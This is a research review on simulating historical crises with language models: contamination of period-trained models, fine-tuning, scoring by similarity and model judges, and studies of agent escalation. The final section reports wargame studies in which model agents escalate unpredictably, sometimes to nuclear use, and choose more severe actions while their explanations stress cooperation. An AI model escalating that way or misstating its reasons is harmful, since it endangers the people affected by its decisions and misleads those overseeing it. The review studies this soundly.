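Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening of a passage, told it when the book was published, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to guess publication dates, then dated the continuations. It placed most of them in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, did far better, although its continuations made less sense.

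Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. After further training on about 2,000 passages, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, produced text with estimated dates close to those of the real books. Underwood and colleagues suspected that their dating model relied on coarse features of style, so they also had people judge the output. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which was then part of Germany, or beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus. For this test they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on roughly 200 of the passages at a time. Expert readers judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. Other experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick out the real one.

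| Source of the text | Difference from real books in estimated dates | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.310 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 | not tested | not tested |
| Real books | 0 | not tested | 56% |

(The difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The figure for GPT-4o is with one example.)

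If readers had been unable to tell the fine-tuned model from the real books, they would have picked each about 43 per cent of the time. The gap between 30 and 56 per cent is therefore considerable, though smaller than for the untuned models.

These tests mostly measure how a text reads, and a simulated Berchtold could write like a modern civil servant and still make the decisions of 1914. But some failures revealed knowledge of later events, which in a replay of July 1914 would include the war. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of the outputs contained remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". The judges also found the work hard. They agreed with one another 79.4 per cent of the time and often had to look up what people in 1914 believed. Researchers who look for hindsight by reading an agent's messages will probably miss much of it.

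### How later facts get into old text

A model trained only on old text should contain no facts from after its cutoff date, but sometimes it does. The largest such model with published details is Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text up to the end of 1930. It cannot play a government in July 1914 for which the outcome is unknown, because its training text includes sixteen years of writing about the war. It is still a useful reminder to check the dates of a model's training text.

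Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, filtered their training texts with a program that looks for anachronistic word sequences. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues write that this can happen when a modern document carries a wrong date or an old document contains a later introduction or footnote. For example, a volume of Bismarck's speeches with a preface from 1925 could add information about the First World War to the training data of a 1913 model if the catalogue gave only the date of the speeches.

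The usual programs for turning scanned pages of old books into text make many mistakes. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained with the same computing power on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70 per cent. Newer programs that use language models transcribe the pages more accurately, but sometimes insert modern facts.

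Another team has traced some leaks to particular books. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's libraries. TypewriterLM nevertheless answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Their filter used the catalogue year, which for a series can be the year of its first volume, so volumes published after 1913 could pass. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

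This error would be especially harmful in a replay of 1914, because series such as yearbooks, parliamentary records and military journals often started long before the war and then reported it in detail.

Luo and colleagues measured leaks by collecting 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and asking several models about 1,744 of them. They chose these events because a modern model could answer the question correctly and the question did not reveal the year. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while the lenient standard required only the information.

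| Model | Events before its cutoff, strict / lenient | Events after its cutoff, strict / lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

(All three are chat versions. TypewriterLM is the version with the larger set of chat examples.)

The low recall rates after the cutoff are less reassuring when compared with the rates before it. TypewriterLM recalled only about one in sixteen of the events from before its cutoff. On the strict standard, it recalled one of 1,168 later events. If it recalled later events in its training text at the same rate as earlier ones, that result would imply that the text contained about sixteen of them, and probably more, because stray volumes mention an event less often than a whole library does. Talkie's strict rate was 0.0 per cent, although its makers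 had already found that it had information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a model's failure to recall later events means little unless it can recall earlier ones.

They also point out that their test cannot detect leaked attitudes. These could matter more than leaked facts in a simulation of 1914. A model that had absorbed some of the 1920s' revulsion at the war might avoid mobilising even if it could not name any of the war's battles.

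### Teaching an old model to converse

After training on books, a model can only continue text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, keeps its base model at this stage and uses tests designed for it. An agent must also answer questions and follow instructions, which models normally learn from thousands of sample conversations. No one in 1913 was writing conversations for this purpose, and if researchers have a modern model write them, they risk reintroducing the later knowledge they excluded from the training data.

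The Ranke-4B team calls its method "uncontaminated bootstrapping" and says it aims to interfere as little as possible with the judgements the model acquired from old texts. In the *History LLMs* discussion, a participant who linked to the project's notes summed up the method as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful". Another participant objected that a model trained on another model's output can pick up characteristics that don't appear in the text. It is hard to say how serious this problem is for Ranke-4B, but GPT-5 was certainly trained on material about the war.

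Levine and colleagues first made questions and answers for Talkie out of period etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's replies and trained Talkie towards replies that Claude judged better, which raised its average mark for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version showed the modern influence by answering in lists, like a web article.

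TypewriterLM's training was the strictest. Luo and colleagues accepted a sample answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The old model then learned from these examples to write questions itself and produced 287,860 more pairs. A small additional set used speakers' own words from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 as the answers. Training on these debates seems to prepare a model better for playing a foreign minister than training on an etiquette manual.

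None of these models follows instructions well. On a test with checkable instructions, Talkie followed 22.6 per cent under strict scoring and GPT-1900 followed 15.4 per cent. TypewriterLM's results did not differ significantly from GPT-1900's. In WarAgent, a model had to choose actions from a fixed list and reply in a fixed format every round.

### A 1913 model in July 1914

It seems that no one has tested one of these models on the July crisis. Neither Göttlich and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues describe doing so, and Luo and colleagues list a model's reactions to "future" events as something still to be studied. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen expects simulations of historical decision-making to become valuable, but treats them as future work.

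The most obvious obstacle is weak reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers on two multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25:

| Model | Text ends | Harder school science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM scores close to chance on the science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters, gets half of them right. Some of the difference comes from the language of the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations, which would have made sense in any century, in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 and Qwen's fell from 66.2 to 54.0, so the gap between them shrank by about half. Anyone testing a 1913 model on the July crisis should therefore write the profiles and news in the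 style of the time. The model would still be a weak player, since even GPT-3.5, which is much more capable, produced agents in WarAgent that declared war more or less at random.

A researcher could avoid the problem of instructions by not asking the model to choose from a list. Luo and colleagues measure how surprising a model finds a text with

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the exact wording. TypewriterLM's average surprise rises from 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. The same kind of calculation could work for decisions. After an account of events up to 25 July 1914, the researcher would compare the probability of a sentence in which Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia with that of a similar sentence in which it agrees to talks. This needs no chat training at all. However, it turns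 the model into a reader who expects one event or another, rather than a government that has to act.

The training text is harder to fix than the format. Göttlich and his colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion, that published writing overrepresents educated people and dominant opinions. For 1914, the more serious problem is that governments kept their most important dealings out of print. A model can learn much more from books and newspapers about how ministers explained a policy in public than about how they bargained with their allies. Wilhelm's promise of 5 July, for instance, reached Vienna in a secret telegram.

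Governments published many of their secret papers from before 1914 in the official collections of the 1920s, so a filter based on publication date removes them. A researcher could restore them by filtering on the date of writing instead and leaving out the editors' notes. But the editors chose those papers during the quarrel over who caused the war, so the selection would reflect hindsight even if every document were genuine.

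Göttlich and colleagues report Ahmad's argument that models trained on historical texts inherit imbalances in which texts survived, which were digitised, and which languages dominate. Later events also affect what people preserve. Friedrich von Bernhardi's *Germany and the Next War*, published shortly before 1914, became famous because war followed, while a forgotten book predicting lasting peace is less likely to have been digitised. A model trained on the surviving books might therefore expect war more strongly than a reader in 1913 did.

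Language is a particular difficulty when one model plays several governments. TypewriterLM was trained only on English text, mostly American with some British, so its Russian or Serbian agent would represent what English-speaking authors thought of Russia or Serbia. Less text is available in other languages. The Polish collection used to train *Wieszcz-XIX*, for example, has 3.1 billion words.

Even a model that knew nothing about 1914 would receive hindsight through its prompt, because the person who wrote the prompt knows what happened. An agent's profile might state that Serbia "sent assassins", as WarAgent's starting event did, or describe exactly the rivalries that later led to war.

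Despite all this, Ranke-4B allows an experiment that no modern model does. The 1913 and 1929 versions presumably have the same size and design, but only the 1929 version was trained on texts about the war. A researcher could give both the same disguised crisis, profiles and actions, and compare how often they go to war. If the 1929 version followed the record more closely, the most likely reason would be knowledge of the war, although the later texts also differ in other ways, such as their view of Germany. If both versions played badly, the comparison would at least show that neither was simply reproducing the record. Talkie allows a similar comparison. Its developers offer a second model, described on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, with the same architecture but trained on modern web text using the same amount of computing.

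### A war that began after training ended

Modern models reason better, and they can't recall the outcome of a crisis more recent than their training data. Testing them on one requires none of this work on old books. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used the Middle East conflict of early 2026. They picked 11 points from 27 February, the day before the Israeli and American strikes on Iran, to 6 March, when Iran apologised to neighbouring countries. For each point they wrote three to five questions with answers they could check later, 42 in all. One asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory, and another whether Qatar's halt in gas production could cause shortages in Europe or Asia. They also asked five broader questions at every point, such as whether the conflict would become a global war.

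Before each question, the model received news articles published up to that moment, newest first, with a limit of about 120,000 tokens. Li and colleagues did not summarise the articles or remove contradictions. Their collection grew from 158 articles at the first point to 1,787 at the last. The model therefore had to make sense of repetition, rumour and conflicting reports, which is much closer to a foreign ministry's situation than WarAgent's paragraph of accurate facts. The model ended each answer with a probability, which two researchers extracted by hand.

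The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and a version of Qwen3.5. Li and colleagues found them most reliable on economic and logistical matters. Claude wrote that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by cancelling cover for ships, even if Iran did not physically block it. GPT-5.4 predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other for gas and that poorer Asian buyers would run short first. The models also handled formal institutions well. Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote that NATO as an alliance would probably stay out because its members had to agree and Iran had not attacked any of them.

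Predicting what individual governments would do was harder. In assessing whether Britain would enter the war directly, Claude and GPT-5.4 gave weight to the fact that Britain had no warships in the Gulf and had refused to join the first strikes. Gemini rated the likelihood "moderate to high", partly because opposition politicians were calling for Britain to enter. Gemini also predicted that Iran would abandon the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Claude judged that a formal withdrawal would be too damaging for Iran.

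Some of the reasoning would be familiar to historians of 1914. On 27 February, Claude argued that the American deployment was so large that it had created its own pressure to attack. Later it suggested that Pakistan's defence pact with Saudi Arabia could draw Pakistan in. Models' training data includes a great deal about mobilisation timetables and alliances before the First World War, and models may apply those ideas to any crisis that looks similar, even one too recent for its outcome to be in the training data.

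### Hindsight in the questions and the news

Li and colleagues already knew how the first weeks had gone when they wrote their paper on 18 March, and this affects some of their judgements. They describe GPT-5.4 and Gemini as susceptible to "diplomatic smokescreens" because both gave diplomacy a fairly high chance the day before the strikes. But Omani mediators were then reporting significant progress in the talks, and calling those reports a smokescreen assumes that the talks could not have succeeded. Someone who gave Grey's conference proposal a fair chance in July 1914 would look just as naive now, but may not have reasoned badly. Li and colleagues also praise models for expecting a wider war than the brief one of June 2025, a forecast that looks better now that the wider war has happened.

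Assigning a high probability to an event that did not occur is a mistake only in a limited sense. Judging forecasts requires many independent cases, and the 42 questions all concern the same eight days of the same war. Once the fighting spread, many of the answers would have changed together. Li and colleagues therefore do not offer the questions as a conventional benchmark and rely mainly on their own reading of the responses.

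They also recognise that "no" may only mean "not yet". Each question had at least a week to resolve, but in 1914 a week would often have been too short. If someone had asked on 5 July, the day of Wilhelm's promise, whether Austria-Hungary would declare war on Serbia, a one-week limit would have made the correct answer "no".

Dating errors can affect today's news as well as old books. Li and colleagues date Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader to 3 March, but they quote Claude discussing "the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei" and what the new leader must do in the responses for 28 February. The quotation may be in the wrong place, or Claude may have relied on an early report. But the study selected articles by publication time and collected their full text from the web, and news sites often rewrite a page without changing its original date. If that happened here, later news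 entered the earlier package, just as Czechoslovakia entered TypewriterLM through the mineral yearbook.

A model's training cutoff also needs checking. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the dates that developers state, the dates that models give when asked, and the dates at which their knowledge of events appears to drop. One version of DeepSeek-V3 gave September 2023 as its cutoff, but the test detected the drop in July 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer stated January 2025, the model gave April 2024, and the test detected drops in February 2023 and December 2024. A researcher who relied on the date either model gave could choose a crisis covered in its training data. Using a model released before the crisis began is safer.

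### From commentary to action

The study achieves its main purpose. If the models' training really ended before the conflict, a correct answer cannot come from memory of the result, whereas GPT-4's alliances in WarAgent might have. But Li and colleagues only asked the models to comment on the war, not to act as participants in it.

A commentator can give an American attack a probability of 60 per cent, but an agent playing the United States has to decide whether to order it, and the other agents then have to respond. The models in the study were commentators. The news for 1 March was the same whatever a model had said about 28 February, and all the models read the same public reports, with no private messages and no government to defend. The results can therefore show whether a model understands why states escalate, but not whether it would escalate in their place.

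A researcher could fairly easily give agents the roles of Iran, Israel, the United States and the Gulf states, start them on 27 February with the same news, and compare their moves with the recorded strikes. This could test whether a capable model reproduces the outcome, the events and their sequence without recalling them. The researcher would have to stop supplying real news after the start, because later reports would reveal what the agents' opponents did in the real war.

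The tests of motive for 1914 depend on private telegrams, minutes and marginal notes, so they could not yet be repeated for the 2026 conflict, whose record consists of public statements and journalism. When a simulated Iran apologises to its neighbours, nobody outside Tehran can yet check whether it did so for the same reasons as the real one.

The official papers on the conflict may stay closed for decades, and by the time they open, new models will have learned about the conflict from their training text. Li and colleagues have archived their models' responses, which preserves the commentary but does not let anyone run a new simulation. To run one at that point, someone would have to have kept a working copy of a model trained before the war.

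## Replays of the Cuban missile crisis and two reactor accidents

Most researchers who replay history still use models that have read about the event, so the value of a replay depends heavily on how they score it. WarAgent compared lists of wars, alliances and mobilisations late in a run, while two newer projects score the steps along the way. One compares the meaning of each simulated decision with what the real government did. The other sets acceptable ranges for a few quantities, such as the length of a delay, and counts the runs that fall inside them. Neither project covers 1914, but either method could work for it.

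### A crisis built from a one-line request

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The crisis lasted thirteen days and ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Researchers have simulated it for decades. Hua and colleagues cite a 1970 computer simulation of presidential decision-making in the crisis.

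*From Script to Stage* introduces FSTS, a system that designs a whole simulation from a short request. The first request was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis." GPT-4o wrote candidate scripts, and copies of GPT-5 mini reviewed them and sent them back for correction. A script contains a goal, the factors that might matter, the results to measure, the settings to try and a storyline. FSTS produced ten candidates and chose one with 29 factors, including each leader's hostility and tolerance of risk. The researchers kept adjusting the request in response to results. In the final version, they asked for a first set of experiments that would reconstruct events "as accurately as possible".

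The Cuban missile crisis replay has only two state agents, the United States and the Soviet Union, and each round is a day. The researchers compared the agents' actions with history on ten dates between 16 and 28 October, and checked the ending separately. On 20 October, for example, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes, and on 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Seven of the ten recorded actions are American, so an average over them reflects the American agent more than the Soviet one. A list of actions for July 1914 could easily become lopsided in the same way if the designer relied mainly on one government's documents.

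The simulated crisis ended in "peaceful resolution, but tense relations", which matches history. The agents' decisions scored 53.50 for similarity to the recorded ones on one measure and 72.50 on the other.

### Similar wording, opposite decisions

The lower figure comes from Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

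cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score of 53.50 is presumably an average cosine similarity of 0.535 multiplied by 100.

This would let a researcher score decisions in 1914 that have no place in a list of wars, such as the ultimatum to Serbia or the proposal to halt in Belgrade. The Jaccard index ignores both. But consider these two sentences:

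- Nicholas ordered general mobilisation against Germany and Austria-Hungary.
- Nicholas cancelled general mobilisation against Germany and Austria-Hungary.

The two sentences differ by one word, and each was true at some point on 29 July. The first decision, repeated the next day, led to the German ultimatum, while the second might have prevented it. Sentence-BERT would probably rate the sentences as very similar, because programs of this kind handle opposites badly. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a widely used program. "Global warming is a hoax" got a similarity score of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised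 their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

The similarity scale is also misleading. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports that most of the programs tested gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs of sentences that people had rated as very different. A score of 0.535 would be unremarkable for such a pair, although the scale varies between programs. *From Script to Stage* gives no baseline for Sentence-BERT. A simple one would compare each simulated decision with the recorded action from a different date. If the American agent's decision for 16 October resembled Kennedy's action of 23 October almost as much as his action of 16 October, the score would mostly reflect shared words such as "missiles" and "Cuba".

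### A model as judge

GPT-5 mini, which gave the higher figure, should easily distinguish an order from its cancellation, so it is probably the better measure. But *From Script to Stage* does not explain what a score of 72.50 means or how many points an agent loses for a wrong decision. The researchers checked model judges against 50 human experts, but only on choosing between scripts. They did not ask historians to score the agents' decisions.

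*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that model judges agree best with people when marking from 0 to 5, and that changing the format of the prompt can change the score. Averaging repeated marks from the same judge reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent bias. In an audit of essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models gave consistent marks that were biased in a direction that depended on the model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that two of the 21 judges they studied gave almost the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt.

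Norman and colleagues also recommend correcting agreement between a judge and people for chance, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a historian and a model each decide whether simulated decisions from July 1914 match the record, and each accepts 80 per cent as matches. They would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agreed 84 per cent of the time, kappa would be only 0.5.

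The FSTS experiments allow a rough check on what the GPT-5 mini score can distinguish:

| Version of the simulation | Similarity to history, judged by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5 |
| Kennedy made consistently hardline | 66.3 |
| Agents without emotions or specialist knowledge | 63.2 |
| No review by the Director agents | 51.4 |
| Agents given only a simple identity label | 42.1 |

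In the run with a hardline Kennedy, American and Soviet forces fought on 23 and 24 October, and the crisis ended in "limited conflict". Yet the run's score fell by only 6.2 points, and by 2.62 points on Sentence-BERT, and was still higher than that of the agents without emotions or specialist knowledge.

Averaging causes part of this. When ten decisions are weighted equally, getting one completely wrong lowers the score by at most ten points, so an agent replaying 1914 could match nine decisions, refuse to mobilise at the tenth and still score 90. A study of escalation should at least report a separate score for each date, so that readers can see where a run diverged from history.

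### Recalling a peaceful ending

FSTS did not disguise the crisis. The agents were the United States and the Soviet Union, one leader was named Kennedy, and the system gave them specialist knowledge. The request to reconstruct events also resembled the instruction to replicate history in WarAgent's undisguised runs. So the agents may have reached a peaceful settlement because every account of the crisis ends with one.

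The system could also steer a run. Under its published procedure, it checks each day whether events have departed from the storyline and, if they have, injects a "correction event" to bring them back. In a replay of 1914, a tsar who held out against mobilisation might receive news that made him change his mind. Any later agreement with history would be partly due to that correction. *From Script to Stage* does not report how often the system made such corrections or how the agents behaved without them. The version without Director review scored much lower, but its scripts were also much worse, with only 43.3 per cent complete and correctly formatted, compared with 96.7 per cent in the full system.

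*AI Arms and Influence* argues that its models were not simply recalling history. They played an invented nuclear crisis that recognisably resembled the Cold War, and they behaved very differently from one another. If the resemblance had determined their behaviour, they should all have managed the crisis carefully and settled it without nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that resemblance to a historical period does not determine the result. It is less reassuring about FSTS, where the designers named the actual crisis and asked for a reconstruction.

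Another FSTS experiment suggests a simpler explanation for the peaceful ending, which is that most settings lead to peace. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of five factors. The published proportions work out to 194 peaceful endings, most of them tense, and 49 wars. If about 80 per cent of combinations end in peace, a peaceful ending under the historical settings is weak evidence about whether those settings are right or whether the agents remembered 1962.

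Knowledge of the outcome can also enter through the choice of decisions to score. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, calls this "briefing-selection leakage". Every fact in an agent's briefing predates the decision, but the briefing's writer chose those facts because of what happened later. The FSTS list describes the Soviet move of 26 October as a signal of "goodwill", although Kennedy could not be sure of that that day. An agent told of the move in those words would have an easier decision than Kennedy did.

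Ghosh's language-model agents ran a simulated company from 1990 onwards. The same model played the company and judged its decisions against history, so the judge had hindsight too. Scores for the historical periods rose over time in all four trajectories, but the judge also found more hindsight in the later decisions, so the higher scores may have come from recall rather than learning.

### Acceptance ranges for reactor accidents

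Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) replayed two nuclear accidents in *TEAM-SimHRA* to study how control-room crews fail. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor for more than two hours before the crew closed a backup valve. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators continued a dangerous test under pressure from a senior engineer until the reactor exploded.

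Each simulation has three agents, all played by DeepSeek-V3.2. They read the same dialogue and receive news of the plant on a fixed historical timetable. Another agent, the moderator, sends them hidden corrections. Afterwards a report agent reads the log and extracts the figures to compare with the accident record. A run passes only if all the required figures fall within their ranges:

| Measure | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
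|---|---|---|
| Suppression of warnings or dissent | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Delay before a correct diagnosis or remedy | 100–170 minutes | No recovery |
| Incorrect procedural decisions | 25–50% | At most 20% |
| Persistence in a wrong interpretation, from 0 to 10 | At least 3 | Not required |
| Pressure passing down the hierarchy | Not required | Yes |

Xiao and colleagues put the real delay at Three Mile Island at 138 minutes. Their passing runs averaged 134.8 minutes, an error of 2.3 per cent. Of the 30 Three Mile Island runs, 23 produced a complete set of figures and 10 of those passed. For Chernobyl, 19 of 20 runs were complete and 10 passed.

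They defend this as an "appropriate and demanding standard". They argue that the historical record is the only ground truth for such accidents, and that a simulation that cannot reproduce a known accident gives little confidence about a future one. The ranges leave room for chance variation, but a run must satisfy all of them together. These are reasonable arguments for using ranges, since a real crew might have taken somewhat more or less than 138 minutes on another night.

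But a range drawn around a known result may be very easy to meet, and most of these ranges were. The Three Mile Island simulation lasts about 150 minutes, so no diagnosis could take longer than the upper limit of 170. Every complete run had a delay of 130 to 140 minutes. For both accidents, the complete runs that failed did so only on incorrect procedures, which the report agent scored anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If it had picked that percentage at random, about 25 per cent of Three Mile Island runs and 20 per cent of Chernobyl runs would have passed. The actual rates were higher, at 43.5 and 52.6 per cent, but they mostly reflect one unreliable measure.

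The moderator makes the close match on delay much less impressive. In pilot runs without it, agents found the right diagnosis substantially earlier than the real crew. Part of the moderator's job was to correct agents who did this, or who abandoned a mistaken interpretation before the real crew had. Xiao and colleagues compare its hidden notes to the institutional pressures on real operators, but unlike those pressures, the moderator's instructions depended on knowing when the crew would find the fault. The equivalent for 1914 would be privately telling the Russian agent on 30 July that the tsar gave way that afternoon.

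The pass rate depends as much on the choice of criteria as on the width of the ranges. Xiao and colleagues list pressure down the hierarchy as part of the historical record at Three Mile Island, but a run could pass without it. Only five of the ten passing runs showed it, so requiring it would have cut the pass rate from 10 in 23 to 5 in 23.

Comparing only the passing runs with history is also misleading. For Chernobyl, the average rate of incorrect procedures was 8.3 per cent in the passing runs, within the historical estimate of 0 to 15 per cent, but 36.1 per cent across all complete runs. The passing runs match the historical estimate because Xiao and colleagues selected them for matching it.

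The simulation also wrongly makes George Kunder the lowest-ranking operator at Three Mile Island. He was the superintendent of technical support and reached the control room about 45 minutes after the accident began. This error matters because measuring how pressure passes down the hierarchy requires correct ranks.

### Ranges for July 1914

Acceptance ranges would still fill a gap in WarAgent's scoring, which ignores pace. They could reject a run in which Austria-Hungary declares war the day after the assassination, even if the final list of wars is perfect. A first attempt might look like this:

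| Interval | In 1914 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination to ultimatum | 25 days | 10–35 days |
| Ultimatum to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia | 5 days | 2–20 days |
| Ultimatum to first general mobilisation by a great power | 7 days | 4–10 days |
| That mobilisation to first war between great powers | 2 days | 1–5 days |

The second range has some basis apart from the known answer, because it runs from the ultimatum's two-day deadline to about the day Conrad's army could first attack. The others are guesses around that answer, so the objection to the Three Mile Island range also applies to them.

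A researcher can at least measure how easy a range is to meet. A great power that mobilised on a random day in the fortnight after the ultimatum would fall within the range of 4 to 10 days half the time. Narrowing the range to 6 to 8 days would reduce this to 21 per cent, but would also reject runs that differ from history by only two days. Agents that choose at random from the action list would give a better baseline, because they would also show how often a run meets several ranges at once.

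The researcher would have to settle the definitions before the first scored run. The table specifies a great power because Serbia mobilised on 25 July. The recorded interval is six days if Russia's cancelled order of 29 July counts and seven if it does not. Each round needs a fixed length, and the simulation must continue well past the upper limits so that a run can be scored as too slow. The researcher also needs a rule for runs in which nobody mobilises. Counting them as failures makes sense for a test of fidelity to 1914, and leaving them out would hide the runs that stayed peaceful.

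Researchers can use pilot runs to find faults in the program, but they should not change the prompts, ranges or required criteria afterwards. The scored runs should have no moderator with knowledge of the historical dates. Researchers should state beforehand what pass rate would count as failure, and report every run, including any that the scoring program cannot read. A simulation that passes no more often than the random agents should certainly count as a failure.

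## How language-model agents escalate in invented crises

A replay of 1914 can be compared with two baselines: agents that choose at random, and the same models' behavior in invented crises. If a model's agents go to war in almost any crisis, they will also go to war over the assassination in Sarajevo. The run will then match the historical outcome without having captured anything about Austria-Hungary, Serbia or the alliances. Researchers have built a number of invented crises since 2024, mainly because armed forces and foreign ministries are starting to use language models. The results of these simulations help to show how much of a simulated war could come from the model or from the design of the game.

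### Eight nations named after colours

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation much like WarAgent. The same model plays all eight agents, each of which governs a nation named after a colour. The nations are simplified versions of real countries, and some want to change the world order while others want to keep it. A run lasts 14 turns, each representing one day. Every turn, an agent writes down its private reasoning, picks up to three of 27 actions, and can send messages. The actions range from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 then summarises the consequences for all the agents.

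The runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or no initial event. Rivera and colleagues graded every action by severity and combined the grades into an escalation score. All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the run began peacefully. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. Nations armed against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises these results and adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also reports that Xu and co-authors found much the same in 12 newer models in 2025.

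Three of the five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which Hua and colleagues also used in WarAgent. So these models tended to escalate even without the roles of 1914. But this tendency can't fully explain why every default WarAgent run ended in a world war. Rivera's agents chose from 27 actions and were told that their decisions had real-world consequences. WarAgent's agents chose from seven kinds of action and were given instructions for a "virtual war game". These differences may affect the results as much as the models do.

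### Comparisons with human players

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results do not show whether people would have escalated less given the same descriptions and actions. A study led by Max Lamparth, one of Rivera's co-authors, compared teams of human players, 214 national security experts in all, with simulated teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and responded differently when the scenario changed.

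A replay of 1914 could use the same check by giving human teams the agents' exact prompts and action list, with the names disguised. If the teams went to war much less often than the agents, the simulated wars would probably reflect the models more than the situation of July 1914.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with students in four training exercises. The exercises concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and, in every round, chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options.

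The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Part of this fall is due to the wildfire exercise, which had the most agreement between models and students but only one round, so it is missing from the second-round figures. Still, with three to six options, a random choice would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models did about as well as chance in the second round.

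All six models also chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, though their explanations generally stressed cooperation and stability. An agent's peaceful explanations are therefore poor evidence that its actions are peaceful. The students' choices also became more severe, so the new situation or the options available in it may have led both the models and the students to choose more severe actions.

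### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most alarming results from invented crises come from *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In each game, two models chosen from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair plays six games and each model plays one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, each side assesses its opponent and forecasts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each has a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models receive only a verbal description.

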